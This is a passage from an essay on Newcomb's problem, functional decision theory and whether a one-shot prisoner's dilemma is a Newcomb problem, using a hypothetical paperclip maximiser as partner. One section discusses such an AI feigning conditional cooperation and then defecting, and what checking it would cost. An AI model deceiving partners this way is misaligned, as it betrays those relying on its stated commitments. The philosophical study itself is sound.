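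Yudkowsky thinks a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choice, and Rachel could have refused the thousand as easily as Irene did. His advice is to "just do the act you envy". But Joyce's Rachel doesn't quite envy the act. If she faced Irene's full box, she would take the thousand as well and leave with $1,001,000. Yudkowsky would reply that people who choose as Rachel does hardly ever face a full box. That is true, but it is a reason to become a different kind of person before the forecast, and Joyce already accepts that.

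Yudkowsky also asks readers to imagine that the boxes contain medicine for a dying daughter. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold a much better one. He expects readers to stop caring about what is reasonable and take only the opaque box. A causal theorist could use the same story to argue for taking both, since a desperate parent would be reluctant to leave behind a serum that might work.

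Whether one-boxing makes people richer is also partly an empirical question. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a policymaker who could get everyone in a population to adopt the same decision theory, for instance through education. Let Δ be the amount by which switching people from EDT to CDT would raise the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. If people's beliefs about the population are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box, switching to CDT gains each person $1,000 but costs them an average of Δ × $1,000,000. They therefore do better with CDT when Δ is less than 0.001.

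This is the same number as in the inequality for one-boxing, but EDT and Sjölander's policymaker can still reach different verdicts. To favour one-boxing, a follower of EDT needs only a correlation between choice and forecast, whereas Sjölander's policymaker needs the theory to affect the forecast. Suppose the predictor bases its forecasts on people's age, sex and education, and well-educated people tend to two-box. One-boxers will be richer on average, but teaching a well-educated person to one-box would only cost them the thousand, because the forecast would stay the same. If the predictor reads neural activity instead, its forecast may change with the person's theory, and learning to one-box could be worth almost a million. The wealth of past one-boxers is therefore poor evidence that a maximiser should one-box, until it knows why they got the money.

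### Objections to functional decision theory

Followers of FDT try to count only the forecasts that depend on their own decision procedure, which avoids some of these mistakes. Schwarz thinks the theory still leads to terrible choices. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, and will never face blackmail again. A follower of FDT refuses, because blackmailers tend to leave such people alone. Schwarz replies that this blackmailer hasn't left the victim alone, so the victim should pay. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

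In another of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So a follower of FDT has children and is worse off than a follower of CDT, who has none.

A commenter answered that these situations are impossible if everyone's predictions are perfect, since a perfect blackmailer would never have approached a follower of FDT. Schwarz replied that he had imperfect predictions in mind. He agreed that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, because they face less blackmail. But he prefers to judge a decision theory by its results in a wide range of problems, however people came to face them, rather than by this average. On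 that test, the follower of CDT who pays the dollar does better than the follower of FDT who is ruined.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes a more extreme case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right, and she explained this in a note. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from the choice. Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100, but a follower of FDT takes Left. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory should require an agent who is certain of each option's result to take the better one.

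Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replied below the essay that one should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before the agent saw the bomb. By that standard, always taking Left saves $100 almost every time and kills the agent once in a trillion trillion times, so the policy is good unless death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Another commenter pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the predictor's simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb in Left, a sensible agent can take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one.

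Part of the horror of the bomb case comes from imagining oneself on fire, and making the agent a paperclip maximiser removes that part. If the bomb would destroy a trillion paperclips and taking Right would cost a hundred, Demski's argument for Left works as before, but it still seems odd for an agent that wants only paperclips to knowingly destroy a trillion of them. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether we judge the act or the policy behind it. MacAskill would judge them separately, so someone could have the best disposition and still act wrongly because of it.

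MacAskill's other objections are about which predictors count for FDT. Suppose that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and that the predictor bases her prediction only on the agent's nationality. She isn't running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so a follower of FDT would apparently take both boxes, even though the usual case for one-boxing depends only on her accuracy. Demski suggested accepting that result. MacAskill replied that FDT would then lose much of its original appeal, but Demski's answer looks reasonable given what Sjölander found about such predictors.

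It is harder to say when two machines are running the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and omits it wherever the ordinary one shows it. The two compute the same function if the foreign sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative". He thinks no further fact settles which function the foreign calculator computes, which would leave it unclear when a follower of FDT should one-box. Demski concedes that the problem is serious but thinks that other theories also face it once agents are computer programs that can prove things about their own actions.

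*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT against the bomb case by arguing that agent and predictor depend on the same function, just as a calculator and someone who predicts its answer both depend on addition. This defence helps only if one can tell when an agent and a predictor depend on the same function. *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"* (2026) keeps the same practical advice but treats following it as something like cooperating with one's past self, which is meant to seem less absurd. People may well care about cooperating with their past selves. But if that is a value, a pure paperclip maximiser doesn't have it, and the advice would no longer apply to agents regardless of what they want.

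### Predicting an alien mind

People usually predict one another by empathy. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky describes this as making one's own brain behave like someone else's and using the result as a forecast. He links it to mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. Sympathy goes further than empathy, as when someone winces because a friend winces, and it changes what people want as well as what they expect. An AI could predict humans without empathy or sympathy by building a separate model of a human, perhaps with different algorithms, and leaving its own state alone. Yudkowsky writes that to a paperclip maximiser, humans are "just machines with pressable buttons".

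Empathy may even be a handicap for a human who has to predict a paperclip maximiser. The human would ask, "What would I do if I wanted only paperclips?" A human one-boxer would then predict that every maximiser takes one box, and a human two-boxer would predict that every maximiser takes both. Either way, the prediction wouldn't depend on how the particular maximiser makes decisions, so a maximiser that knew this should take both boxes. It has a reason to take one only if the human has a model of how it actually chooses, and the human can't infer its decision theory from its values alone. Neal expects much of a predictor's skill to come from working out which decision method each participant will use.

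The predictor's model of the agent could be fairly crude. Neal argues that someone with enough money and flexible ethics could already predict human choices well enough by sorting people into categories, and that people predicted this way should take both boxes. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. On one view of consciousness he considers, the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it wasn't the real participant. Even a follower of causal decision theory should then take one box, because they might be the simulation, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the box.

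Let c be the probability that a paperclip maximiser is the predictor's simulation, and suppose that the simulation's choice determines whether the predictor makes the million paperclips. One-boxing then causes an expected gain of c × 1,000,000 paperclips and an expected loss of (1 − c) × 1,000, so it is better when c is more than 1/1,001. At c = 1/2, the expected gain is 500,000 paperclips and the expected loss is 500. A selfish human who might be a simulation could wonder why they should care how much money the real person gets, but the maximiser wants the paperclips to exist whoever receives them.

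On Neal's account, an agent that follows causal decision theory would take both boxes if the predictor uses categories and one box if the predictor simulates the agent. On MacAskill's reading, an agent that follows functional decision theory would do the same, but for different reasons. In both cases the choice depends on how the predictor makes its predictions, and the agent doesn't need to share the predictor's goals.

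In a comment on his own essay, Yudkowsky wrote that even paperclip maximisers might take one box. He thought that, by extension, they might cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a partner they believed could predict their decision, though they would never like each other. But such a partner has a payoff of its own and gets more by defecting whatever it predicts, whereas Newcomb's predictor has nothing to gain by filling the box and has finished acting before the agent chooses.

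## Whether a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems

Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, differing only in inessential details. If he is right, someone who thinks it rational to take only one box can conclude that it is also rational to cooperate. Lewis himself thought it rational to take both boxes, and therefore to defect.

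### From prediction to partner

Lewis begins by changing the prisoners' rewards. Each prisoner has a transparent box with a thousand dollars in it, and may take it or leave it. Taking it counts as defecting. (He calls it "ratting", because he considers it rational.) A prisoner who leaves the thousand gets no reward for that, but the partner receives a million dollars in an opaque box. With the player's winnings first, the results are:

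| | Partner leaves the thousand | Partner takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Player leaves the thousand | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| Player takes the thousand | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

Each prisoner is $1,000 better off for taking the box whatever the other does, and if both take it they miss a million each, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. One prisoner's situation comes down to three facts:

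1. The prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. The prisoner may also get a million, but nothing they do now affects whether they get it.
3. The prisoner gets the million if and only if the partner leaves the other thousand.

The first two facts also hold in Newcomb's problem, but instead of the third, the chooser gets the million if and only if somebody predicts that they will leave the thousand. The rest of the argument removes every feature of this prediction that the puzzle doesn't need.

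The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it, though predicting early is a good way to ensure that. Nobody has to believe the prediction either. A machine could run some process and pay out the million whenever the result would have justified predicting that the chooser would leave the thousand. Lewis calls such a process potentially predictive. His main example is a simulation, which puts a replica of the chooser in a replica of the situation to see what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, beads on an abacus that correspond to the chooser in some complicated way, or another person who faces the same choice. The other prisoner is such a person, so the condition about prediction becomes the condition about the partner.

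Another prisoner may be a poor replica, so Lewis relies on a low threshold for the average estimated reliability, above which EDT and CDT disagree. The threshold is 0.5005 when the prizes are a thousand and a million, but it depends on the prizes. In the running game, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the partner 2, so the ratio r is 1/2 and the threshold, (1 + r)/2, is 0.75. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici 2023) gives an example with prizes of $1,000 and $1,100, where the threshold is above 0.95. A stranger whose choice predicts a player's own only slightly better than a coin toss would therefore make EDT and CDT disagree in Lewis's case but not in the running game.

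Some dilemmas don't fit the scheme exactly. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, whereas Lewis's thousand adds the same amount whether or not the million arrives. The dominance argument still works, but average reliability alone no longer determines what EDT recommends. If the partner is equally likely to match either choice, EDT recommends cooperating when the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

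Some people would leave the thousand because those who leave it usually get their million, and some would cooperate because cooperators usually have cooperating partners. Lewis says they hold "one opinion in two guises". His own argument for taking the thousand is also an argument for defecting, and he applies it even to prisoners who are certain that they will decide alike. He used the claim that the two problems are the same to answer people who refuse to learn anything from a puzzle as outlandish as Newcomb's. If he is right, Newcomb problems are common in real life, because prisoner's dilemmas are.

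### How alike the prisoners must be

Jordan Howard Sobel replied in 1985 that only some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems. According to Badici, Sobel argued that a player can be nearly certain that both prisoners will make the same choice without thinking that their own choice affects their partner's or is even evidence of it.

Suppose a player in the running game is 99% sure to defect and, on separate grounds, is 99% sure that the partner will defect. The chance that they make the same choice is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 98%. But the partner is still 99% likely to defect if the player cooperates. Cooperating is worth 0.02 and defecting is worth 1.02, so even a follower of EDT defects.

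Badici accepts that such cases exist but denies that they count against Lewis, because a good replica must reason in a similar way, not just probably do the same thing. Lewis's own measure supports this. The player's estimate of the partner's reliability is 0.99 given defection and 0.01 given cooperation, which averages to 0.5, no better than chance. Lewis wrote in a footnote that if a partner fell below the threshold, everybody should defect on any theory, but that one might still legitimately call the situation a version of Newcomb's problem.

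That keeps the identity true but makes it less informative. If the label "Newcomb problem" covers cases where one player's choice is no guide to the other's, then calling a prisoner's dilemma a Newcomb problem doesn't imply that a one-boxer should cooperate in it. Sobel's case could also arise between agents with unrelated values. Humans and a paperclip maximiser might both be nearly sure to defect, each for their own reasons, and their matching choices would be no argument for cooperating.

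José Luis Bermúdez made a stronger objection in 2013. He argued that the dilemma is a Newcomb problem only if the prisoners are highly confident that each is a good replica of the other. But prisoners who are that confident can't take seriously the two outcomes in which their choices differ. He concluded that they no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, because only two of the four outcomes are left.

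Badici replies that Lewis never required such confidence. Lewis's condition requires only a process whose result could support a prediction, and a mediocre replica can provide one. In the running game, for example, a follower of EDT already cooperates at a reliability a little over 0.75, when there is still almost a one in four chance that the choices will differ. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also defends Lewis against Bermúdez.

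Exact copies are a better case for Bermúdez, since the players can rule out two of the outcomes. But someone who faces a perfect predictor can likewise rule out leaving with $1,001,000 or with nothing. If ruling out outcomes means that the copies aren't in a real prisoner's dilemma, it should also mean that this person isn't in a real Newcomb problem, so the parallel between the two still holds. It's not obvious that either conclusion follows, because a player who is sure that an outcome won't happen can still ask what it would have paid, and the causal theorist's argument requires only that.

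In his reply to Bermúdez, Badici also assumes that both players know they are rational and in symmetrical circumstances. Two human prisoners can perhaps take this for granted. Humans facing a paperclip maximiser know that its payoffs have the same pattern as theirs. They wouldn't need to share its goals, but they would have to find out whether it is rational in a way that makes its choice a guide to their own. Lewis mentions that Lawrence Davis had discussed partners who are alike because both are rational. He adds that partners could also be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality.

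### Whether the predictor is a player

In 2015 Bermúdez tried a different argument, that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem can't be the same because the prisoner's dilemma is a strategic choice and Newcomb's problem is a parametric one. In a parametric choice, one agent decides and the environment fixes everything else. In a strategic choice, what is rational for each player depends partly on what the others do.

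Bermúdez gave three reasons for not treating the predictor as a player, and Badici disputes all of them. The first is that the predictor in effect knows what the chooser will do, but even a very reliable predictor may be wrong. The second is that the chooser's act determines the forecast, so the predictor doesn't really choose, but the puzzle requires that the act have no causal influence on the forecast. The third is that the predictor has no preferences among the outcomes, but Badici thinks it must at least prefer being right to being wrong.

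Suppose he is correct, and give the predictor 1 for a right forecast and 0 for a wrong one. The predictor is now a player, but it is a very different sort of player from a partner in the running game:

| | What the predictor gets | What the partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box, or cooperates | 1 for filling the box, 0 for leaving it empty | 2 for cooperating, 3 for defecting |
| Player takes both boxes, or defects | 0 for filling the box, 1 for leaving it empty | 0 for cooperating, 1 for defecting |

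This predictor does best by matching the chooser, whereas the partner does best by defecting whatever the prisoner does. So Badici may well be right that both problems are games, but they are different games because the second player's incentives differ. Lewis's three facts cover only one prisoner's winnings and what they depend on, and leave out what it costs the partner to supply the million.

Woodward (2006) similarly points out in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* that both prisoners rank the outcomes selfishly and can benefit each other by cooperating, while it is unclear what would benefit the predictor. He can infer at most that the predictor would like the chooser to get something but not everything.

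Giving the predictor suitable preferences can bring Newcomb's problem closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, considers versions in which both parties prefer a correct prediction of one-boxing to a correct prediction of two-boxing, but two-boxing and a forecast of two-boxing form an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing course alone. A predictor that gets 2 for correctly forecasting one-boxing, 1 for correctly forecasting two-boxing and 0 for any mistake would produce such a case. Even then, only the chooser is tempted to depart from the better outcome, because a predictor that expects one-boxing would lose 2 by leaving the box empty.

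Woodward mainly objects that Lewis's prisoners play once, whereas Nozick's chooser faces the last of a series of choices, since the predictor has often been right about that chooser before. The real dilemmas that Lewis called common are also repeated, as when two countries decide on trade barriers or two firms set prices. Woodward argues that someone who plays repeatedly against a predictor slightly better than chance does better by always taking only the opaque box. Schmidt-Petri's *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2005) also recommends taking one box if the problem repeats indefinitely, but both boxes if it occurs only once.

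This weakens Lewis's claim to have found Newcomb's problem in everyday life more than it weakens the identity, which was about single rounds. Repetition can also let a choice causally affect later predictions. If the predictor learns from past choices, leaving the thousand today helps to fill the box tomorrow, and a follower of CDT can accept that as a reason to leave it. If the predictor relies on a fresh brain scan each time, a follower of CDT will take both boxes in every round, and Woodward's point is then the familiar one that one-boxers end up richer.

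A long series also gives the chooser grounds for trusting the forecast. Leslie (1991) imagines a chooser who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding as randomly as possible at the last moment, and has found the forecast correct every time. That would be excellent evidence of the predictor's skill, even against someone trying to be unpredictable. Humans who meet a paperclip maximiser only once have no such evidence.

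### A partner who gains by being trusted

Newcomb's problem stipulates that the predictor forecasts accurately and that it fills the box if and only if it forecasts one-boxing. People mostly argue about the first stipulation, but in a prisoner's dilemma the second is harder to satisfy.

Suppose the partner in the running game can secretly watch the player's move before making its own, instead of predicting it. If the player cooperates, the partner can get 2 by cooperating or 3 by defecting, so it defects if it cares only about its own payoff in this one game. It also defects if the player defects. The partner's perfect information therefore gives the player no reason to cooperate unless the partner also has a policy of answering cooperation with cooperation. Newcomb's predictor has such a policy because the puzzle's author gave it one, but a real predictor that wanted to keep its million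 dollars might not.

Wei Dai made the comparison in a 2009 post, "Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma". Yudkowsky had persuaded him to take one box, but Dai wasn't yet ready to cooperate in a one-shot dilemma. Yudkowsky had said that he would cooperate with a paperclip maximiser if he expected it to cooperate if and only if he did. Dai worried that the maximiser would want to convince Yudkowsky of this and then defect. Yudkowsky would have to use resources to check, and if checking took more than cooperation could gain, they wouldn't cooperate.

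The chooser in Newcomb's problem would also like to cheat, by looking like a one-boxer and then taking both boxes, but the puzzle assumes that the predictor sees through this. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma is both tempted to cheat, like the chooser, and in danger of being fooled, like a bad predictor. Dai observed that, in contrast to Newcomb's problem, the usual analysis of the one-shot game assumes that players can't convince each other of any link between their choices. He suspected that this assumption is false for some kinds of agents when the stakes are high enough.

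In the running game, let t be the probability that the partner is sincere, meaning that it predicts the player perfectly and cooperates if and only if the player does. Otherwise it is an impostor that always defects. For someone who counts such links between choices, cooperating without a check is worth 2t. Defecting is worth 1, since both kinds of partner then defect. Suppose a completely reliable check reduces the player's payoff by k. Checking, then cooperating if the partner passes and defecting if it fails, is worth 2t + (1 − t) − k, or 1 + t − k.

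If t is 0.4, a player who can't check should defect and get 1, so a check is worth up to 0.4. If t is 0.8, the player could cooperate unchecked for 1.6, so a check is worth up to 0.2. The check is worth the most, 0.5, when t is 1/2. But t can also depend on whether partners expect to be checked. Partners who can choose what to be, and expect players to trust them unchecked, have a reason to be impostors, because an impostor that passes for sincere gets 3 where a sincere partner gets 2.

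Dai later raised the same difference as an objection to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, calling it a fatal flaw in the chapter that tries to derive "ought" from "is". Yudkowsky agreed that the incentives differ and that they might complicate the dilemma's logical structure. He suggested treating a decision to put effort into finding a way to defect as a defection, or a probable one. A player who could detect its partner looking for a way to defect would then defect without waiting to see whether the partner found one. That policy seems sensible, but it helps only a player who can see how its partner is thinking, which Dai said might take a lot of resources.

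Another reader complained that letting the players prove things to each other replaces the prisoner's dilemma with a different game, without the awkward feature that made it interesting. Someone replied that Dai had offered the proof as one obvious, if inconvenient, way for a player to show that it would cooperate if and only if the other did, and wasn't calling the proof itself a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, the proof changes how much each player knows about the other but not the payoffs.

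### Two conditional cooperators

Even if both players are sincere, the dilemma differs from Newcomb's problem in a way Yudkowsky described in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a post about problems he couldn't solve. In Newcomb's problem, the reader knows from the start how the predictor will respond. In the dilemma, each player wants to cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on theirs, so each player's condition depends on the other's in an infinite regress.

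If two players predict each other perfectly, and each cooperates if and only if they predict that the other will, they could both cooperate or both defect. In either case, both predictions are right and both players have followed their rule. Their rules and accuracy don't determine which happens, even though each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. This ambiguity doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's action doesn't depend on a prediction made by the chooser.

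*Timeless Decision Theory* offers a way to end the regress in this game. If each player expects the other to reason the same way about a symmetrical problem and reach the same conclusion, the only outcomes left are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. Yudkowsky had no general method for cases with many agents and asymmetrical choices.

Unrelated values don't in themselves break the symmetry. The payoff table stays the same if the humans are swapped with the maximiser and lives with paperclips. A difference in ability might break the symmetry, for instance if the maximiser could predict the humans but not vice versa.

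### Which parts of the case for one-boxing carry over

Two of the four premises in the case for one-boxing apply unchanged to the prisoner's dilemma. A player can still maximise expected utility, and can still calculate it using the probability of each outcome given each act. A third premise, that p is above the threshold, can also hold but is harder to satisfy, because the threshold is 0.75 in the running game and 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem.

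The remaining premise is that the forecast is right with probability p whichever option the agent takes. Its counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma is that the partner will probably match the player's choice, whether the player cooperates or defects. In Newcomb's problem this follows from the predictor's skill and its rule for filling the box, but in the dilemma it needs a further reason, either that the two players reason similarly or that the partner reciprocates. Relying on reciprocity also requires an explanation of why the partner would give up the extra payoff for defecting against a cooperator.

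The causal argument for two-boxing depends only on the player having no effect on what the other party does, which is equally true whether that party is a predictor, a copy or a paperclip maximiser. Lewis was therefore right about his own side of the dispute, since anyone who takes both boxes for his reason should also defect in a prisoner's dilemma. A one-boxer can consistently cooperate or defect, depending on the partner.

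A partner may refrain from exploiting the player because it faces a Newcomb problem of its own. Suppose the player notices a plan to exploit them with probability d, and defects if they do. Planning to exploit is then worth 1 × d + 3 × (1 − d), or 3 − 2d, to the partner. Sincerity is worth 2 if the player always recognises it, so the partner does better to be sincere if its plans are visible more than half the time. But it will choose sincerity for this reason only if it counts the player's forecast as a one-boxer would. A maximiser that follows CDT will defect however transparent it is if it can no longer affect the forecast by the time it acts, and a player who can see this should defect too.

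## Cooperating because two choices are correlated

A partner who would gain by defecting may still make the same choice as the player because both think about the problem in the same way. If the two choices are correlated strongly enough, a player who cooperates can expect a payoff of nearly 2, and one who defects can expect little more than 1. But even people who reject causal decision theory disagree about how alike the players have to be.

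### The symmetry argument

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport gave an early version of the argument in 1966, and the philosopher Lawrence Davis developed it in 1977. Both players are rational and face the same payoffs, so the same reasoning is correct for both, and they will make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are therefore mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation.

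Hofstadter (1985) made the argument famous in *Metamagical Themas*. The book reprints his 1983 *Scientific American* column about a letter he sent to twenty friends. Each friend had to choose once between C (cooperate) and D (defect), and that choice would count in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, both players would get $3 if they both cooperated and $1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 in total if everybody cooperated and $19 if everybody defected. Hofstadter told them that they were all about equally bright and that they should try to get as much money as possible, not to beat the others.

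Douglas Hofstadter expected most of the twenty players in his one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate, but fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. He thought that even the cooperators had cooperated for the wrong reasons. One had flipped a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

Hofstadter's own argument for cooperating uses an analogy with arithmetic. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. If reasoning alone settles what to do in the dilemma, everyone who reasons correctly must reach the same answer. A player who sees this only has to ask whether they would be better off if everyone cooperated or if everyone defected.

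Hofstadter knew that this sounded like a belief in magic. A pupil who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 now expects to find 39 in the other pupils' envelopes, but she doesn't think their answers have just changed. Hofstadter thinks a player who switches from defecting to cooperating should revise their expectations in the same way, even if the others' choices are already in sealed envelopes.

Hofstadter calls players superrational if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on. Superrational players can also randomise. If both players in the running game cooperate with probability q, each expects 2q² + 3q(1 − q) + (1 − q)², which simplifies to 1 + q, so they do best to cooperate for certain. Randomising does help in another of his puzzles, where twenty people can each claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything if two or more do.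 Because superrational players all reason alike, they should all claim with the same probability. The best choice is 1/20, which gives a chance of almost 38% that exactly one of them wins.

### Whether symmetry favours cooperation

The economist Ken Binmore calls this kind of reasoning the fallacy of the twins. He argues that if the players can't choose differently from each other, they aren't playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses independently. If they can, each must consider what would happen if they alone changed their choice, and a player who defects while the other cooperates gains 1 over mutual cooperation. On this view, rational players will choose alike because both will defect. *Superrationality*, a post on the extropy-chat mailing list, similarly objects that superrational players attend to only one of the constraints on what rational players do.

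The objection that this changes the game resembles Bermúdez's objection to Lewis, and the same reply works. All four outcomes remain possible unless the similarity is perfect. Hofstadter adds that the temptation to defect depends on the partner thinking differently. He compares it to wishing that a friend with exactly your taste in music would go to the worse of two concerts and report back. A friend whose taste is closer to yours would give a more useful report but is less likely to go to that concert.

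Binmore's claim that rational players will both defect is harder to answer. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, wants to show that cooperation can be rational, but he thinks Davis's argument for it "takes its conclusion for granted". Davis relies on what Spohn calls the mirror principle, that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Two players who both follow the dominance argument and defect also satisfy this principle.

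Symmetry supports the claim that the players' choices will match, but a player also needs a reason to choose the option that is better if both choose it. EDT and FDT supply that reason, but a follower of CDT can accept everything Hofstadter says about arithmetic and still defect. Superrationality therefore seems better understood as a reason to expect matching choices, to be combined with a decision theory that takes the matching into account, than as a rival to these three theories.

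The mailing-list post puts more weight on the argument's unpopularity. Hofstadter failed to convince his friends, and according to the post, no experts were using superrationality to analyse games twenty years later. Theorists have since developed several formal versions of it. The friends' response also matters because even a superrational player should defect against people who will defect anyway.

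Suppose a superrational partner makes the same choice as the player, any other partner defects, and the partner is superrational with probability q. Cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 1, so the player should cooperate only if q is above 1/2. A superrational partner makes the same calculation. If two superrational players each put q at 0.4, both defect, even though each has a partner who would have made the same choice to cooperate.

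Hofstadter noticed something similar in a dilemma that his friend Bob Wolf invented. Twenty people can each push a button for a guaranteed $100, or refrain and get $1,000 if nobody pushes. Refraining is better only if there is more than a 1/10 chance that all nineteen others refrain. If the others decide independently, each must be more than about 89% likely to refrain. A player who suspects that one person might waver begins to waver too, then realises that everyone else is probably doing the same. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and thinks that clever players suffer from it more than slow ones.

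### How much correlation is enough

Let c₁ be the probability that the partner cooperates given that the player cooperates, and c₀ the probability that the partner cooperates given that the player defects. The dependence between the choices, s, is the difference between them:

s = c₁ − c₀

In the running game, cooperating is worth 2c₁. Defecting is worth 3c₀ + 1 × (1 − c₀), or 1 + 2c₀. Cooperating leads by:

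2c₁ − (1 + 2c₀) = 2s − 1

A follower of EDT should therefore cooperate if s is above 1/2. If the player expects a match with probability p whichever choice they make, then c₁ is p, c₀ is 1 − p and s is 2p − 1, so p must be above 3/4 for EDT to recommend cooperating. This is the same as Lewis's threshold, because the average reliability he used always equals (1 + s)/2.

The player's choice should depend on s, the difference between c₁ and c₀, rather than on how likely the partner is to cooperate overall. If c₁ is 0.95 and c₀ is 0.9, the partner is very likely to cooperate, but the player should defect because s is only 0.05. If c₁ is 0.6 and c₀ is 0.05, the partner is much less likely to cooperate, but the player should cooperate because s is 0.55.

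A typical person's own choice gives them only weak evidence of what another player will do. Suppose a player considers every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100% equally likely. Learning that one person cooperated raises the expected rate to 2/3, and learning that one person defected lowers it to 1/3. A player who treats their own choice as one such observation has an s of 1/3, which is too low to justify cooperating. Evidence about other people's choices reduces s further. Five of the first seven friends Hofstadter heard from had defected. A player who knew this would expect a rate of 4/10 after cooperating and 3/10 after defecting, so s would be only 0.1.

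One of the friends, Scott Buresh, came close to making this kind of estimate. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical and predicted six or seven cooperators. He was right about the number, and he himself defected. Hofstadter complains that Buresh treated the others' choices as fixed and ignored that they might be calculating just as he was. But Hofstadter's argument requires the players to share the reasoning that settles their choices, and sharing a few mixed feelings is weak evidence that two people will make the same final choice.

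How often two choices match matters more than why they sometimes don't. Leslie compares two computers that model a prisoner and get the prisoner's choice wrong 8% of the time, one because its power supply is irregular and the other because its model is crude. He thinks this difference shouldn't affect the prisoner's choice. In the running game, cooperating with either computer would be worth 1.84 and defecting 1.16. Leslie would also cooperate with a partner that fails to match 35% of the time, because his prisoner would gain a million minutes of freedom from mutual cooperation and only a thousand from mutual defection. With the smaller gains in the running game, cooperating with that partner would be worth 1.3 and defecting 1.7.

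### Adding sympathy

A player may have some sympathy for the partner, measured by w, as well as some reason to expect a matching choice. If the player cooperates, the partner gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, for an expected payoff of 3 − c₁. If the player defects, the partner gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, for an expected payoff of 1 − c₀. The player's cooperation therefore raises the partner's expected payoff by 2 − s. Adding w times this to the player's own expected gain shows that cooperating is better when:

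−1 + 2s + 2w − sw > 0

The −1 is what the player gives up by cooperating. The player expects to get 2s back through the correlation and values the direct benefit to the partner at 2w. The last term is negative because a partner who cooperates also gives up 1, and a sympathetic player counts that as a loss.

If s and w are both 0.3, the total is −1 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.09, or 0.11, so the player should cooperate. With either of them at 0.3 and the other at zero, the total is −0.4 and the player should defect. The table gives the dependence that a player needs at various levels of sympathy, and the corresponding probability of a match:

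| Sympathy (w) | Dependence needed (s) | Match needed (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The formula is symmetric in s and w, so the table also shows how much sympathy a player needs at a given dependence. People usually have some of both, and the combination may explain cooperation between them that neither sympathy nor dependence could explain alone.

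But w involves an exchange rate between one agent's payoffs and the other's, while s, the dependence, does not, because it is a difference between two probabilities. Multiplying the partner's payoffs by ten turns the condition into −1 + 2s + 20w − 10sw > 0, so a much smaller w is enough, but with w at zero the condition is still s > 1/2. Humans who face a paperclip maximiser therefore need to know how its choice is related to theirs, but not how many lives a paperclip is worth. The first question may be just as hard, but unlike the second it is about facts.

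### What the two agents must share

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a deterministic AI system and its perfect copy in distant rooms with identical whiteboards. Whatever the AI writes on its board, the copy will write on its own. If the two then play a prisoner's dilemma, each can be certain that the other will make the same choice.

In notes on this example, Nate Soares argues that two agents can cooperate if they share only the procedure that decides whether to cooperate, which is a small part of either mind. Two different people who each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh would probably draw different pictures, even with a bonus for matching. But they could both recognise a simple game, do the same sums and make the same choice. Carlsmith replied that if his procedure were running in a squid-person ten light years away, it would still feel as though he were controlling something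 else. Soares would say that neither controls the other and that their shared procedure determines what both do.

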